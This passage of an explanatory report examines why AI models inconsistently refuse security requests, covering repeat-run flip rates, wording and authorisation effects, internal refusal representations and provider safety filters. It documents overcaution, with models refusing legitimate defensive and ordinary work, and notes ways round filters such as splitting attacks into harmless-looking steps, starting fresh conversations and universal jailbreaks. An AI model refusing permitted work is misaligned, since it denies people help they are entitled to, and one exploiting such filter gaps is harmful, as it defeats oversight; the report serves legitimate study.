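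The flip rate depends even more on how partial help is counted than on the choice of judge. Across the four models, it averaged 24.9 per cent with three labels. It fell to 17.8 per cent when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4 per cent when he counted it as refusal. So on about one prompt in nine, a model complied fully in some runs but only partly or not at all in others. For the engineer, a change from a full answer to a partial one could be as serious as a refusal, and a test with only two labels may miss it.

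### Which prompts flip

Instability was heavily concentrated in copyright requests, such as requests to reproduce a protected text. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89 per cent of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with 22 per cent of the 118 hacking prompts and 14.3 per cent of all prompts. The category figures are rough. They imply slightly more unstable prompts than the overall figure does, unless some prompts fell into two categories.

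He also found that the prompts a model complied with more often were less stable, and suggested that models waver on borderline requests. That is plausible, but the pattern is partly a result of how he chose the prompts. The models refused most of them, so a prompt that got any compliance would usually have mixed labels. With a set of mostly legitimate requests, the correlation could easily reverse, and the prompts with the most refusals would look unstable.

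Larsen also estimated how many times an attacker would need to make a request to get help. It would typically take two attempts for combinations of prompt and model that had produced at least one compliant answer, but only 454 of the 3,504 combinations had done so. The other 87 per cent produced no compliant answer in 20 runs.

### Flip rates and the number of runs

A flip rate means little unless one knows how many times the tester sent each prompt. If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing both decisions at least once in n runs is

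1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that a set of runs includes both refusals and non-refusals is 1 minus the chance that every run is a refusal, minus the chance that none is. For a prompt that the model refuses 90 per cent of the time, this is 1 − 0.59 − 0.00001, or about 41 per cent, over five runs and about 88 per cent over twenty.

| Chance of refusal on each run | Flip seen in 2 runs | Flip seen in 5 runs | Flip seen in 20 runs |
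|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 90% | 18% | 41% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | more than 99.9% |

The model behaves the same way across each row, and only the number of runs changes. Two laboratories testing the same model on the same prompts could therefore correctly report flip rates of 41 per cent and 88 per cent. The share of pairs of runs that disagree is a better basis for comparison. For a prompt refused 90 per cent of the time, this share averages 18 per cent regardless of the number of runs.

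Larsen's figures rise much more slowly than those in the middle row. With the Claude judge, Llama's flip rate was 23.6 per cent over the five runs at temperature 1, and adding the 15 runs at lower temperatures raised it only to 27.3 per cent. Far more prompts would have flipped if the model had refused each one about 90 per cent of the time. A minority of prompts seem to flip easily while the rest hardly ever do, so an organisation might constantly get inconsistent answers to one kind of request and never to another.

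Testing a prompt only a few times can miss a real problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that three or fewer runs per prompt were not enough to judge how often a model's safeguards failed. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use tools, counts a test as failed if any of several runs ends in an unsafe action, and every model it tested did worse as the number of runs rose. Even 20 identical results are not conclusive, because a model that answers a request one time in ten would refuse it all 20 times in about 12 per cent of such tests.

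The formula assumes that each run is independent, which may not hold at temperature zero. If the tester sends all 20 requests during a quiet hour, they may run in batches of the same size and produce the same text, while requests sent in the next day's traffic may produce different text. Spreading the runs over several days would better reflect what a customer would experience.

### Repeat runs on frontier models

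Larsen's numbers do not apply directly to the security teams' complaints. His prompts were harmful, so the models should have refused them every time, whereas the engineer's request is legitimate. The models he tested have 7 to 12 billion parameters and are much weaker than those Cloudflare or Hugging Face used. He warns that larger and closed models may behave differently.

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) tested four newer models on a different subject. It asked them to use misleading rhetoric, such as a personal attack on the speaker, to answer claims. Each model received each of 1,200 combinations of claim and prompt five times at a temperature of 1. GPT-5.5 gave mixed decisions on about 7.5 per cent of the combinations, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1.6 per cent and Grok 4.3 on 0.2 per cent. The last two hardly ever refused, so they had few opportunities to be inconsistent.

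Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 47.3 per cent of all runs, but it refused all five runs for only 39.6 per cent of the combinations. The other refusals came from combinations with mixed results, each with at most four refusals in five runs, so at least 9 per cent of its combinations were mixed. These two frontier models were clearly inconsistent on some prompts, though each made the same decision every time on many others.

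Frontier models can be completely consistent when a request is plainly dangerous. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 15 biology prompts that any well-trained model should refuse, running each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and four Claude models, refused all 75 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72 times, or 96 per cent of the time. Its other three responses came from between one and three prompts, so its flip rate, the share of prompts it refused on some runs but not others, was between 7 and 20 per cent.

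The perfect scores for the Claude models are weak evidence about sampling, because a filter produced all of their refusals in this test. A filter that reads only the request classifies the same text each time, so it could refuse every time even if the model's own answers varied. If the filter also reads the model's output, the text it classifies changes from run to run, and it may block one response and pass another.

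The closest evidence on security work comes from tests of agents. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) ran five trials of 20 challenges on each of eight models. Six models refused at most 5 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 refused 62 per cent. In *MobileCybench* (2026), agents made two attempts to find vulnerabilities in mobile apps. Provider safeguards intervened in 24 of 96 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 42 of 99 with Opus 5, but in none of the 177 runs with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

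Such totals don't show how much of the variation is random. If every Opus 5 run had the same 42 per cent chance of a refusal, two attempts at the same task would get different results about half the time, whereas if the task alone determined the result, they would never differ. The task clearly mattered for Opus 4.8, since 21 of its 52 runs involving a malicious app had a refusal, compared with three of 44 involving a remote attacker.

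Models can also refuse ordinary work on some runs and not others. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, reports that Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook an agent's own files for untrusted code that needed a malware check and refused to edit them. Its designers added an instruction to prevent this, but the model still refused in one run. These refusals are closer to the engineer's case than refusals of Larsen's harmful prompts are, because there was no reason to refuse.

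Framing is probably a bigger reason than chance that similar requests get different answers. In Kanke's test, GPT-5.5 gave mixed decisions on fewer than one combination in 12 when he repeated the prompt exactly, but its refusal rate rose from zero to almost 100 per cent when he changed the framing around the same claims.

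## Why do wording and context change the answer?

A language model calculates its reply from all the text in its context, so one word, a sentence about who is asking, or a file opened an hour earlier can turn an answer into a refusal. During a student cyber-defence competition, models refused requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" nearly three times as often as other requests. Yet about seven in eight refused requests contained none of those words, and requests that claimed permission were refused more often than those that didn't.

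### The competition study

These figures come from *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI published in March 2026. They analysed 2,390 exchanges, each a single request and its reply, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In the competition, student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. Because it was an approved exercise, the researchers treated every refusal as a mistake.

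The researchers counted 291 refusals, or 12.2 per cent of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 per cent. All three models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current models refuse. The researchers count one reply per request, which suggests that the three models handled different requests. That could explain some of the difference in their refusal rates.

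Refusals were most common for system hardening (tightening a computer's settings to make it harder to attack), at 43.8 per cent, followed by malware analysis at 34.3 per cent, vulnerability assessment at 22.7 and incident response at 18.9. Log analysis had no refusals. Campbell and colleagues do not give the number of requests for each task, so 43.8 per cent could mean 7 refusals in 16 requests or 70 in 160. Their listed methods include comparing each team's refusal rate with its score, but they give no result, so it is unknown whether refusals lowered any team's score.

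Oddly, models refuse hardening tasks most often. The researchers attribute refusals to language that overlaps with that of attacks. This fits malware analysis well, but hardening is among the most defensive kinds of security work. The way they detected refusals may partly explain the result.

### Errors in counting refusals

Campbell and colleagues used a program that counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a set list of phrases. Some of these, such as "I'm unable to", usually do mark a refusal, but others, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", belong in many good answers about securing a server. The program would count a refusal even if a model told a student exactly how to block potentially malicious traffic.

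The researchers say they counted vague, generic guidance, but the published list has no phrases for it. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale's website, calls the 12.2 per cent "outright refusal" and adds that non-actionable answers would raise the figure. This conflicts with the researchers' description, and neither gives a separate rate for over-sanitised answers.

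To check the program, three of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand. The program classed 50 per cent of them as refusals, the researchers classed 35 per cent as refusals, and the two agreed on 80 per cent of the replies. It follows that the program wrongly flagged 35 replies, about a third of those it flagged, and missed five refusals.

The published rates are not necessarily upper bounds, although Campbell and colleagues conclude that they are. The program flagged half of the sample but only 12.2 per cent of the full set, so the sample can't have been a simple random sample. If the program's error rates were the same throughout, about 189 of its 291 flags (65 per cent) would be real refusals, and it would have missed about 105 refusals among the other 2,099 replies (5 per cent). The total would be about 294 refusals, almost exactly the published number.

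The overall rate may be about right even though many individual labels are wrong. Comparisons between groups are less reliable. Requests with attack vocabulary get more replies about attacks, and those replies are more likely to contain a phrase such as "potentially dangerous". Some of the measured effect of vocabulary could therefore come from the detector mislabelling these replies.

### Attack vocabulary

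The researchers searched the requests for 11 terms, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass". Models refused 30.5 per cent of the requests that contained at least one of these terms and 11.2 per cent of the rest. The two groups contain different requests written by students, although the paper describes them as semantically equivalent. Someone who mentions a payload may also be asking for something riskier.

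The published rates imply the size of each group. If a share x of requests contained a listed term, 30.5x + 11.2(1 − x) must equal the overall 12.2, so x is about 5 per cent. The same method gives the other sizes.

| Requests | Refusal rate | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.2% | 2,390 |
| With a listed attack term | 30.5% | 120 |
| Without one | 11.2% | 2,270 |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% | 135 |
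| Without one | 11.6% | 2,255 |
| With both an attack term and a claim | 50.0% | 10 |

About 254 refusals came from requests without an attack term and about 37 from requests with one, so a list of banned words could not have produced most of the refusals.

Campbell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. One classifier used only the presence of attack terms and authorisation claims. Another used each request's embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They scored the classifiers by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen refused request a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

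The embeddings scored an AUC of 0.827, while the terms and claims together scored 0.572. A listed term nearly triples the refusal rate, but so few requests contain one that it does little to predict refusals overall, so the low score is about what one would expect. A rule that predicts a refusal whenever a request contains a listed term catches 13 per cent of the refusals and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the answered requests. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of 1 and the difference between those shares, so here it is (1 + 0.13 − 0.04) ÷ 2, or about 0.54.

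Predicting refusals from the task alone scored only 0.569, so the tasks with very high refusal rates must have made up a small part of the data. This is another reason to be careful with the 43.8 per cent refusal rate for hardening.

Campbell and colleagues infer from the embedding result that models refuse requests whose meaning is close to harmful material. The test supports only a weaker claim, that refused requests share something that an embedding captures. This could be their subject, their style or even real risk, since the refusals of a model that refused exactly the most dangerous requests would also be easy to predict. The boundary between refused and answered requests is also not sharp: on average, about two-thirds of the ten requests most similar to each refused one had received an answer.

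In his summary, Campbell still attributes the refusals mainly to surface vocabulary. Showing that a word causes refusals would require changing that word and keeping the rest of the request the same. The paper's appendix is meant to provide such a test, but the instructions printed there are for the rewriting model to remove claims of authorisation and keep the attack terms.

### Claims of authorisation

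Students sometimes mentioned that they were on the defending team or that the exercise was official. Models refused 21.8 per cent of these requests, compared with 11.6 per cent of the others. The highest refusal rate in the data, 50 per cent, was for requests with such a mention that also contained an attack term, but there were only about ten of these, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent.

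Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A justification may mark the request as sensitive, or models may have learned that attackers often pretend to have permission.

A third possibility is that people justify themselves when their request looks bad. In the paper's only printed example, a student who wanted to train other competitors asked for a tool to try default passwords on every web application on a network. The purpose may be innocent, but an attacker would want the same tool. The paper's list of authorisation phrases also includes "pentest" and "CTF" (capture the flag, a type of hacking contest), both of which often involve offensive work. The comparison may therefore partly be between offensive and defensive requests.

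The rewording test was meant to deal with this problem. A language model rewrote refused requests to remove the claim of authorisation but keep the technical content, and the refusal rate for the group fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent, or by about 11 refusals. However, the models would probably have answered some of the refused requests on a second attempt anyway. If they would have answered 37 per cent of them, chance would explain the whole fall. That seems high, so the rewording may well have had some effect, but the paper gives no significance test. It also describes no control in which the researchers sent the same requests again unchanged, which would have shown how much of the fall was chance. In the printed example, the rewrite also changed wording other than the claim of authorisation.

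*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test from law. The researchers gave four small open-weight models 1,000 harmless questions that sound harmful. Each model received every question on its own and again after a sentence in which the user claimed a legal role. The researchers ran the models on their own machine at a temperature of zero, so no provider's filter affected the answers and there was little random variation.

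| Model | Refused with no role | Refused with a defence lawyer's role | Refused with a supreme court role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The researchers used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions whose outcome changed. If the role made no difference, about as many questions should change from refusal to answer as from answer to refusal. In every model except Qwen, far more changed from answer to refusal, and different phrasings of the same roles gave similar results. The underlying questions stayed the same, so riskier requests cannot explain the increase in refusals.

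But the effect varied widely by language and model. The supreme court role raised Apertus's refusals from 1.4 to 25.1 per cent in French, but only from 1.9 to 3.5 per cent in German. When Kucherenko and colleagues asked for the key facts in paragraphs from real Swiss judgments, the role raised Llama's refusals in English from 18.8 to 69 per cent, while Gemma refused almost nothing with or without it. They did not test an introduction of similar length unrelated to authority, so some of the increase might come from adding any introduction.

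A model may be right to become more cautious after such a claim if attackers make it more often than defenders do. In the invented group of 950 defenders and 50 attackers, if 6 per cent of the defenders and 30 per cent of the attackers claimed authorisation, 57 defenders and 15 attackers would do so. Attackers would then make up 21 per cent of those making the claim, compared with 5 per cent of the whole group. It is not known whether attackers really make the claim more often, and the competition data cannot be used to find out because they contain no attackers' requests.

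### Tests on 2026 models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the competition requests on 2026 models. The closest test is in *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from known vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, a model has to analyse the flaw, write a proof of concept and write a full exploit. In one experiment, the researchers gave five models 50 of these three-part tasks, first with no introduction and then with four introductions that each offered a realistic reason for the work. They classed the analyses and the less dangerous proofs of concept as safe, giving 73 safe requests and 77 risky ones.

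GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash hardly reacted to the introductions. Claude Opus 5.5 became less helpful. It helped with 39 of the 73 safe requests without an introduction and 27 to 37 with one, and it refused every risky request either way. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, refusing 42 of the 77 risky requests without an introduction and 16 to 39 with one.

Saebo and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance could easily explain a change of two or three requests, but not a fall from 42 refusals to 16. Explaining oneself therefore has no consistent effect across current models. With Opus 5.5, a defender who does so could lose help with legitimate work. Terra made the opposite error, helping with tasks that the researchers considered too dangerous when the request included a sentence that anyone can type.

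The reaction to a request's wording may come from the provider's filter rather than the model. In the full benchmark, provider filters and switches to fallback models produced 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals by closed models, or 99.5 per cent. All but five of Opus 5.5's refusals were switches to another model. The competition study and the legal study describe how a model's trained refusals respond to wording, but the refusals people get when using these closed models for security work today will mostly come from a filter.

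Filters can be sensitive to wording in ways that are hard to explain from outside. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), a study of how models make risky choices, had to exclude Opus 5.5 from its analysis because the model refused 70 per cent of the scenarios about AI systems and 33 per cent of those about people. Neither the expected value of a choice nor the spread of its possible results explained the pattern, and the filter did not return a reason. Two earlier Anthropic models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, had refused nothing.

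### Context beyond the request

Most security requests reach the model along with other text. A company that deploys a model usually starts the conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about the model's role and limits. The earlier messages, any files the user has shared and the output of any tools the model has used follow it. The model receives all of this as one long sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each part begins. As it processes each token, it draws on information from earlier tokens, so a malicious script that an agent opened an hour ago can still affect the scores for "I can't" and "Here".

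Small shifts in those scores matter most when a decision is close. The engineer with the invoice program may word her request carefully, but the model also calculates its reply from the hostile invoice and attack log if she has pasted them in. This is one possible reason OpenCode's models helped at first and refused once the investigation reached suspicious code. It might also explain how an unrelated change to a project's environment could alter the decision in Cloudflare's test, if the agent had read those details.

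The designers of the 1GC-7RC benchmark found with Opus 4.7 that system prompts can reduce mistaken refusals, but not reliably. Campbell and colleagues worry that a system prompt describing an agent as an authorised defender could increase refusals, as the students' claims seemed to. They tested only single requests, so this remains a guess.

In experiments, longer contexts have both raised and lowered refusal rates. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of other text. With random text after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80 per cent to 10 per cent according to the paper's summary, but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high.

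These changes are hard to interpret because the extra text also made the models worse at the tasks themselves. Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 per cent. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, and they could not rule out filters run by the companies that served the models. Still, a safety test with short prompts may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves late in a long investigation.

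Relevant context had a smaller effect in the CyberDualEval experiments. There were 41 refusals over the 50 tasks when GPT-5.6 Terra kept its earlier analysis in context while moving on to the proof of concept and the exploit, and 44 when each stage began afresh. The source of the refusals changed more than the total, with the model's own refusals rising from one to six and the filter's falling from 43 to 35. Each version was run only once, so this only hints that the model and the filter can respond to the same context in opposite ways.

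Agents can also gather context themselves by inspecting the system a user wants to test. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* found that they rarely do this before deciding whether to refuse. The researchers built simple practice pages, each with an obvious flaw, and presented them under the web addresses of real organisations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused to test any of them, and two of the three explained that the address belonged to a real site. Inspecting the page would have shown that it was only a practice page. But Sonnet 4.5 never refused to test realistic pages set into real websites. The researchers wanted agents to investigate those sites and then refuse, which happened in only 18 of 800 runs.

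The researchers recommend that agents inspect a target before deciding. This would help the engineer, whose target is clearly a test copy. It would help less with a live system, because inspection may show who owns it but not whether the owner has agreed to the test. The researchers concede that an agent cannot reliably verify authorisation.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

Refusal rates show that wording matters, but not where in the model's processing the decision goes wrong. Researchers can examine that processing directly in open-weight models. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. If requests of one kind have hidden states that are similar to each other and different from those of another kind, the model has represented the distinction in some form.

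Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those just before the reply, after the markers that close the user's turn. The states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and mainly by whether the model would refuse just before the reply.

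The most useful cases were harmless requests that a model wrongly refused, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, which contains a violent word. At the end of the request, the models' internal representations of these questions grouped with those of other harmless requests, but just before the reply they grouped with those of refused requests. This means the models refused requests that they had represented as harmless.

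The researchers then altered these representations to test whether the model uses them, which grouping alone doesn't prove. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests, which they call the harmfulness direction, and a similar refusal direction. Then they asked the model whether various harmless requests could cause harm, to which it should normally answer no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of the answers to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally left them at no. The harmfulness direction seems to affect how the model assesses a request, and the refusal direction seems to affect its tendency to refuse.

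If the same holds for security work, a word like "payload" might trigger a refusal even when the model has represented the request as harmless. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, since their harmless examples were general. When they used the internal assessment as a classifier, it correctly labelled 79 to 100 per cent of the harmless requests that had been wrongly refused, depending on the model. It recognised only 55 to 94 per cent of the harmful requests that the models had wrongly answered, so it could not safely replace a refusal policy.

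In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's mistaken refusals vary more than its correct ones. They gave the model ordinary tasks, such as translating a sentence or judging its tone, using alarming text. The shift in the model's hidden states was much the same whenever it correctly refused a harmful request, but was smaller and differed from task to task when it wrongly refused a harmless one. An adjustment that weakened refusals in general suppressed the correct ones more than the mistaken ones. A developer who fixes over-refusal in translation may therefore need a separate fix for malware analysis.

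The two studies do not fully agree. Zhao and colleagues found that the hidden states of wrongly refused requests were among those of refused requests just before the reply, whereas Maskey and colleagues found them still among those of answered requests for the same task. This may be because Maskey and colleagues wrapped their text in a few standard tasks, and the type of task dominated the hidden states. Later work has largely kept the distinction between harmfulness and refusal, but suggests that refusal itself is more complicated. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of replies to people with suicidal thoughts, describes the two processes as apparently separable and notes that refusal may involve more than one direction.

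*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused less often when a request involved using a tool, though the size of the drop varied between models. It also reports that the internal process behind refusals differed depending on the context. Findings from tests that use single questions may therefore not carry over to agents, which work mainly through tools.

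The distinction matters for repairing a model. A model that represents a harmless request as harmful needs better training examples, whereas one that represents the request correctly and refuses anyway has a fault in how it turns that assessment into a reply. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* makes the same point about encoded prompts, where refusal rates cannot separate the two faults. The paper tried to separate them using hidden states but withdrew the attempt because the measurement was defective. For closed frontier models, only the developers can try this, since outsiders have no access to the hidden states.

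## What do safety filters outside the model add?

A safety filter can block a request, send it to an older model, stop an answer partway or count the request against the user's account. Filters produced nearly all of the closed models' refusals in the CyberDualEval tests, so they probably cause much of the variation that security teams see. The result can depend on the rest of the conversation and who is asking. It can also depend on the date, because providers keep changing their filters.

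### The path of a request

Suppose the engineer with the invoice program sends her function to a hosted model and asks for a proof of concept. The service first checks whether her account can use that model, and whether the provider has restricted her access or relaxed her filters. An input filter then classifies the request. If the request passes, the model answers or refuses, and an output filter checks the text as the model writes it.

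OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, describes a two-tier filter that checks prompts, answers and an agent's use of tools. A fast classifier only flags whether the text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns it to a category in OpenAI's policy. Low-risk dual use covers ordinary and educational security work, while high-risk dual use includes complex exploits and large-scale scanning. Harmful actions include malware and the theft of credentials on other people's systems.

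According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, programs that use the company's models through its API receive a block as a normal response with the status code 200, which means success on the web. One field gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped, and another may name a category such as "cyber". If the filter acted before the model wrote anything, the content is empty.

This can mislead automated systems. Suppose the engineer's company has a program that sends 500 files to the model overnight and lists the flaws in the replies. If the program checks only whether a request returned an error, a blocked file will look the same as a file with no flaws. The output filter can also stop an answer partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text.

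OpenAI's API returns the error code "cyber_policy" for a blocked request, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. It returns the same code when OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn a customer's access, so an engineer may have to send a plainly harmless request to find out which has happened.

| Result | How it appears |
|---|---|
| Answer | A reply from the chosen model |
| Trained refusal | A reply in which the model declines the task |
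| Block by Anthropic's filter | Status 200, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping |
| Block by OpenAI's filter | A safety message, or a "cyber_policy" error on the API |
| Fallback routing | A reply from another model, usually with a notice |
| Suspended access | On OpenAI's API, a "cyber_policy" error |

### Anthropic's blocked categories and fallbacks

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides the work its filters block into two categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or mass data exfiltration, are almost always malicious. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building offensive tools, have legitimate defensive purposes but could do serious harm. The filters block both by default, and verified access can lift only the dual-use blocks. The engineer's proof of concept probably counts as dual use.

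These two categories apply to the Opus and Sonnet models. When Anthropic revised its verified access in October 2026, it kept a list of activities it bars for every customer, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (overloading a system so nobody can use it) and any request with a stated malicious intent.

Fable 5 has broader filters, and the security requests they flag go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic designed the filters to cover offensive work in general because the underlying model was also good at other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving between machines. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still warns users of Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect "high fallback rates" in security work.

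Later Opus models have narrower filters. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and 5.5 may pass a request to Opus 4.8 if it involves writing exploits, penetration testing or searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities. Users can still ask them to search source code for vulnerabilities. If the engineer had only the compiled program, her search for the missing length check might go to Opus 4.8.

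Anthropic calls falling back to an older model "a far better experience than an outright refusal", which is true when that model can do the task and its own filters allow it. But the filters on Opus 4.8, the fallback model, block exploits by default, so a request for a proof of concept could be blocked again after the fallback.

Fallback routing also adds some variation. API customers have to turn it on, and if the older model is overloaded, they get the refusal instead. The same request might therefore get an answer on a quiet night and a refusal the next afternoon. If the filter stops a streamed reply midway, the older model continues from the newer model's unfinished text, but if the customer asked for the whole reply at once, the older model starts over.

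### OpenAI's rules since February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It could not rule out that the model had reached the level of cyber capability it calls "High", so it applied the safeguards for that level. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at security work. The checks were mostly on accounts, and customers who lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

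At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line coding tool told users about the switch, although the API's logs showed which model had replied. OpenAI promised notices elsewhere within days. Until then, some users could have received GPT-5.2's answers without being told.

OpenAI's current API rules still depend heavily on the account. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model. A business that serves many people can label its requests with an identifier for each user, and OpenAI may then cut off only that user, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. For customers whose data it has agreed not to store, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, presumably because it can't review their earlier ones.

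Customers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. A wrong decision could outlast an emergency such as the attack on OpenCode, which lasted 48 hours.

OpenAI introduced another kind of monitor with Astra, a more capable model it announced in September. This monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its authority. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that such checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious connection to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops, so an unattended agent could fail at a step that a person would have approved.

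### Why filters block harmless follow-ups

Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory. If the engineer pastes in an exploit she found online and then asks for a two-line summary for her manager, a filter may flag the summary because the exploit is still in the conversation, even if the model would have written it. Anthropic warns that the old request may trigger the filter again if she switches back to the newer model after a fallback. Editing the earlier message often helps.

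On the API, a fallback can also affect later messages without a new decision by the filter. If the customer has fallbacks turned on, Anthropic sends further requests in the same conversation straight to the older model for about an hour, which avoids attempts that would probably fail. Anthropic does not guarantee this routing, so a later message may still go to the newer model.

Something similar may explain why all 181 turns in O'Reilly's test of Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8. If the routing already worked this way in June, the filter may have made only a few decisions, which the system then repeated.

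A filter that checks only the latest message can miss an attack divided into steps that each look harmless. OpenAI lists this among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex and calls it under-studied. It has since expanded the context that its monitors use for high-risk users of Astra. In November, Anthropic opened a public test of a system that looks for misuse spread across many requests while keeping the data in the customer's own cloud, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

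A defender can often avoid a block by starting a new conversation without the hostile material. Attackers can do the same, so this workaround may not last.

### Why two users get different results

Providers also consider the user's history. OpenAI's system card describes "strikes" that build up on an account and can lead to an expert review. With Astra, OpenAI also made the model itself refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Anthropic says it is factoring "account trust signals" into its filters but doesn't list them. Two engineers could therefore send the same request to the same model and get different decisions.

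Counting flags over time works well for most people, who will rarely trigger more than a few false alarms. It works less well for security staff, because an engineer who writes proofs of concept every day may trigger the filter every day, much as an attacker would. OpenAI responded in February by requiring frequent users of high-risk functions to verify their identity.

Verified access can greatly increase the share of prompts a model completes. Logan Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, reports completion rates of 1.5, 2.0, 57.3 and 95.0 per cent on one set of prompts, depending on the model variant and the account's access level. Kelly attributes most of the refusals by the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol to filters, which OpenAI removes for approved defenders, and the rest to the model's training.

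Even approved customers can get different results, depending on a setting in their requests. According to OpenAI's help pages, a program that uses GPT-6.1 Terra with relaxed filters must ask for them in each request and use the newer of two OpenAI interfaces. If one employee's program leaves the setting out, it gets the standard filters, and nothing in an ordinary reply shows the mistake.

### Why results change between dates

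Upgrading to a newer model can add a filter that the old one didn't have. In June 2026 Anthropic noted that Opus 4.6 had no blocking cyber safeguards. Anthropic's verified access covered Opus 4.7, which implies that 4.7 did have them. A team that switched from 4.6 to 4.7 that spring could have found that some requests stopped working.

Users then complained about Claude Code. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a user quotes a message saying that the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". The message was harsher than the policy, under which a block alone does not indicate a violation. It suggested editing the request, starting a new session or trying an older model. The user applied for verified access and got it within days, but it did not cover work such as writing ransomware. Other users complained of being blocked while auditing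 their own systems or loading software onto their own circuit boards.

Anthropic responded to the wider complaints in June, after Fable 5 had intensified them. Its developer account said the company was adjusting the cyber and biology filters to trigger less often on harmless requests, and asked users to report mistakes, according to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Anthropic also stopped concealing its interventions against the development of rival models. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff".

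The cyber filter became stricter again within weeks. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocked the technique behind the export controls in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic expected this version to flag more harmless coding. A team that tested Fable in mid-June and again in July could have seen different decisions on identical requests.

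Other changes are harder to notice. Some of OpenAI's model names are aliases that can later point to a different model. Anthropic recommends a fallback model for each category and can change its recommendation, so customers who accept the default may start getting answers from another model without changing their code.

### What the filters stop

The evidence that filters stop attackers is mixed. OpenAI had testers spend more than 3,500 hours attacking the slower tier of GPT-5.3-Codex's filter. They found 132 cases it had wrongly let through and six universal jailbreaks, techniques that got harmful answers to every request in a small test set. The UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on 77.8 per cent of its test requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

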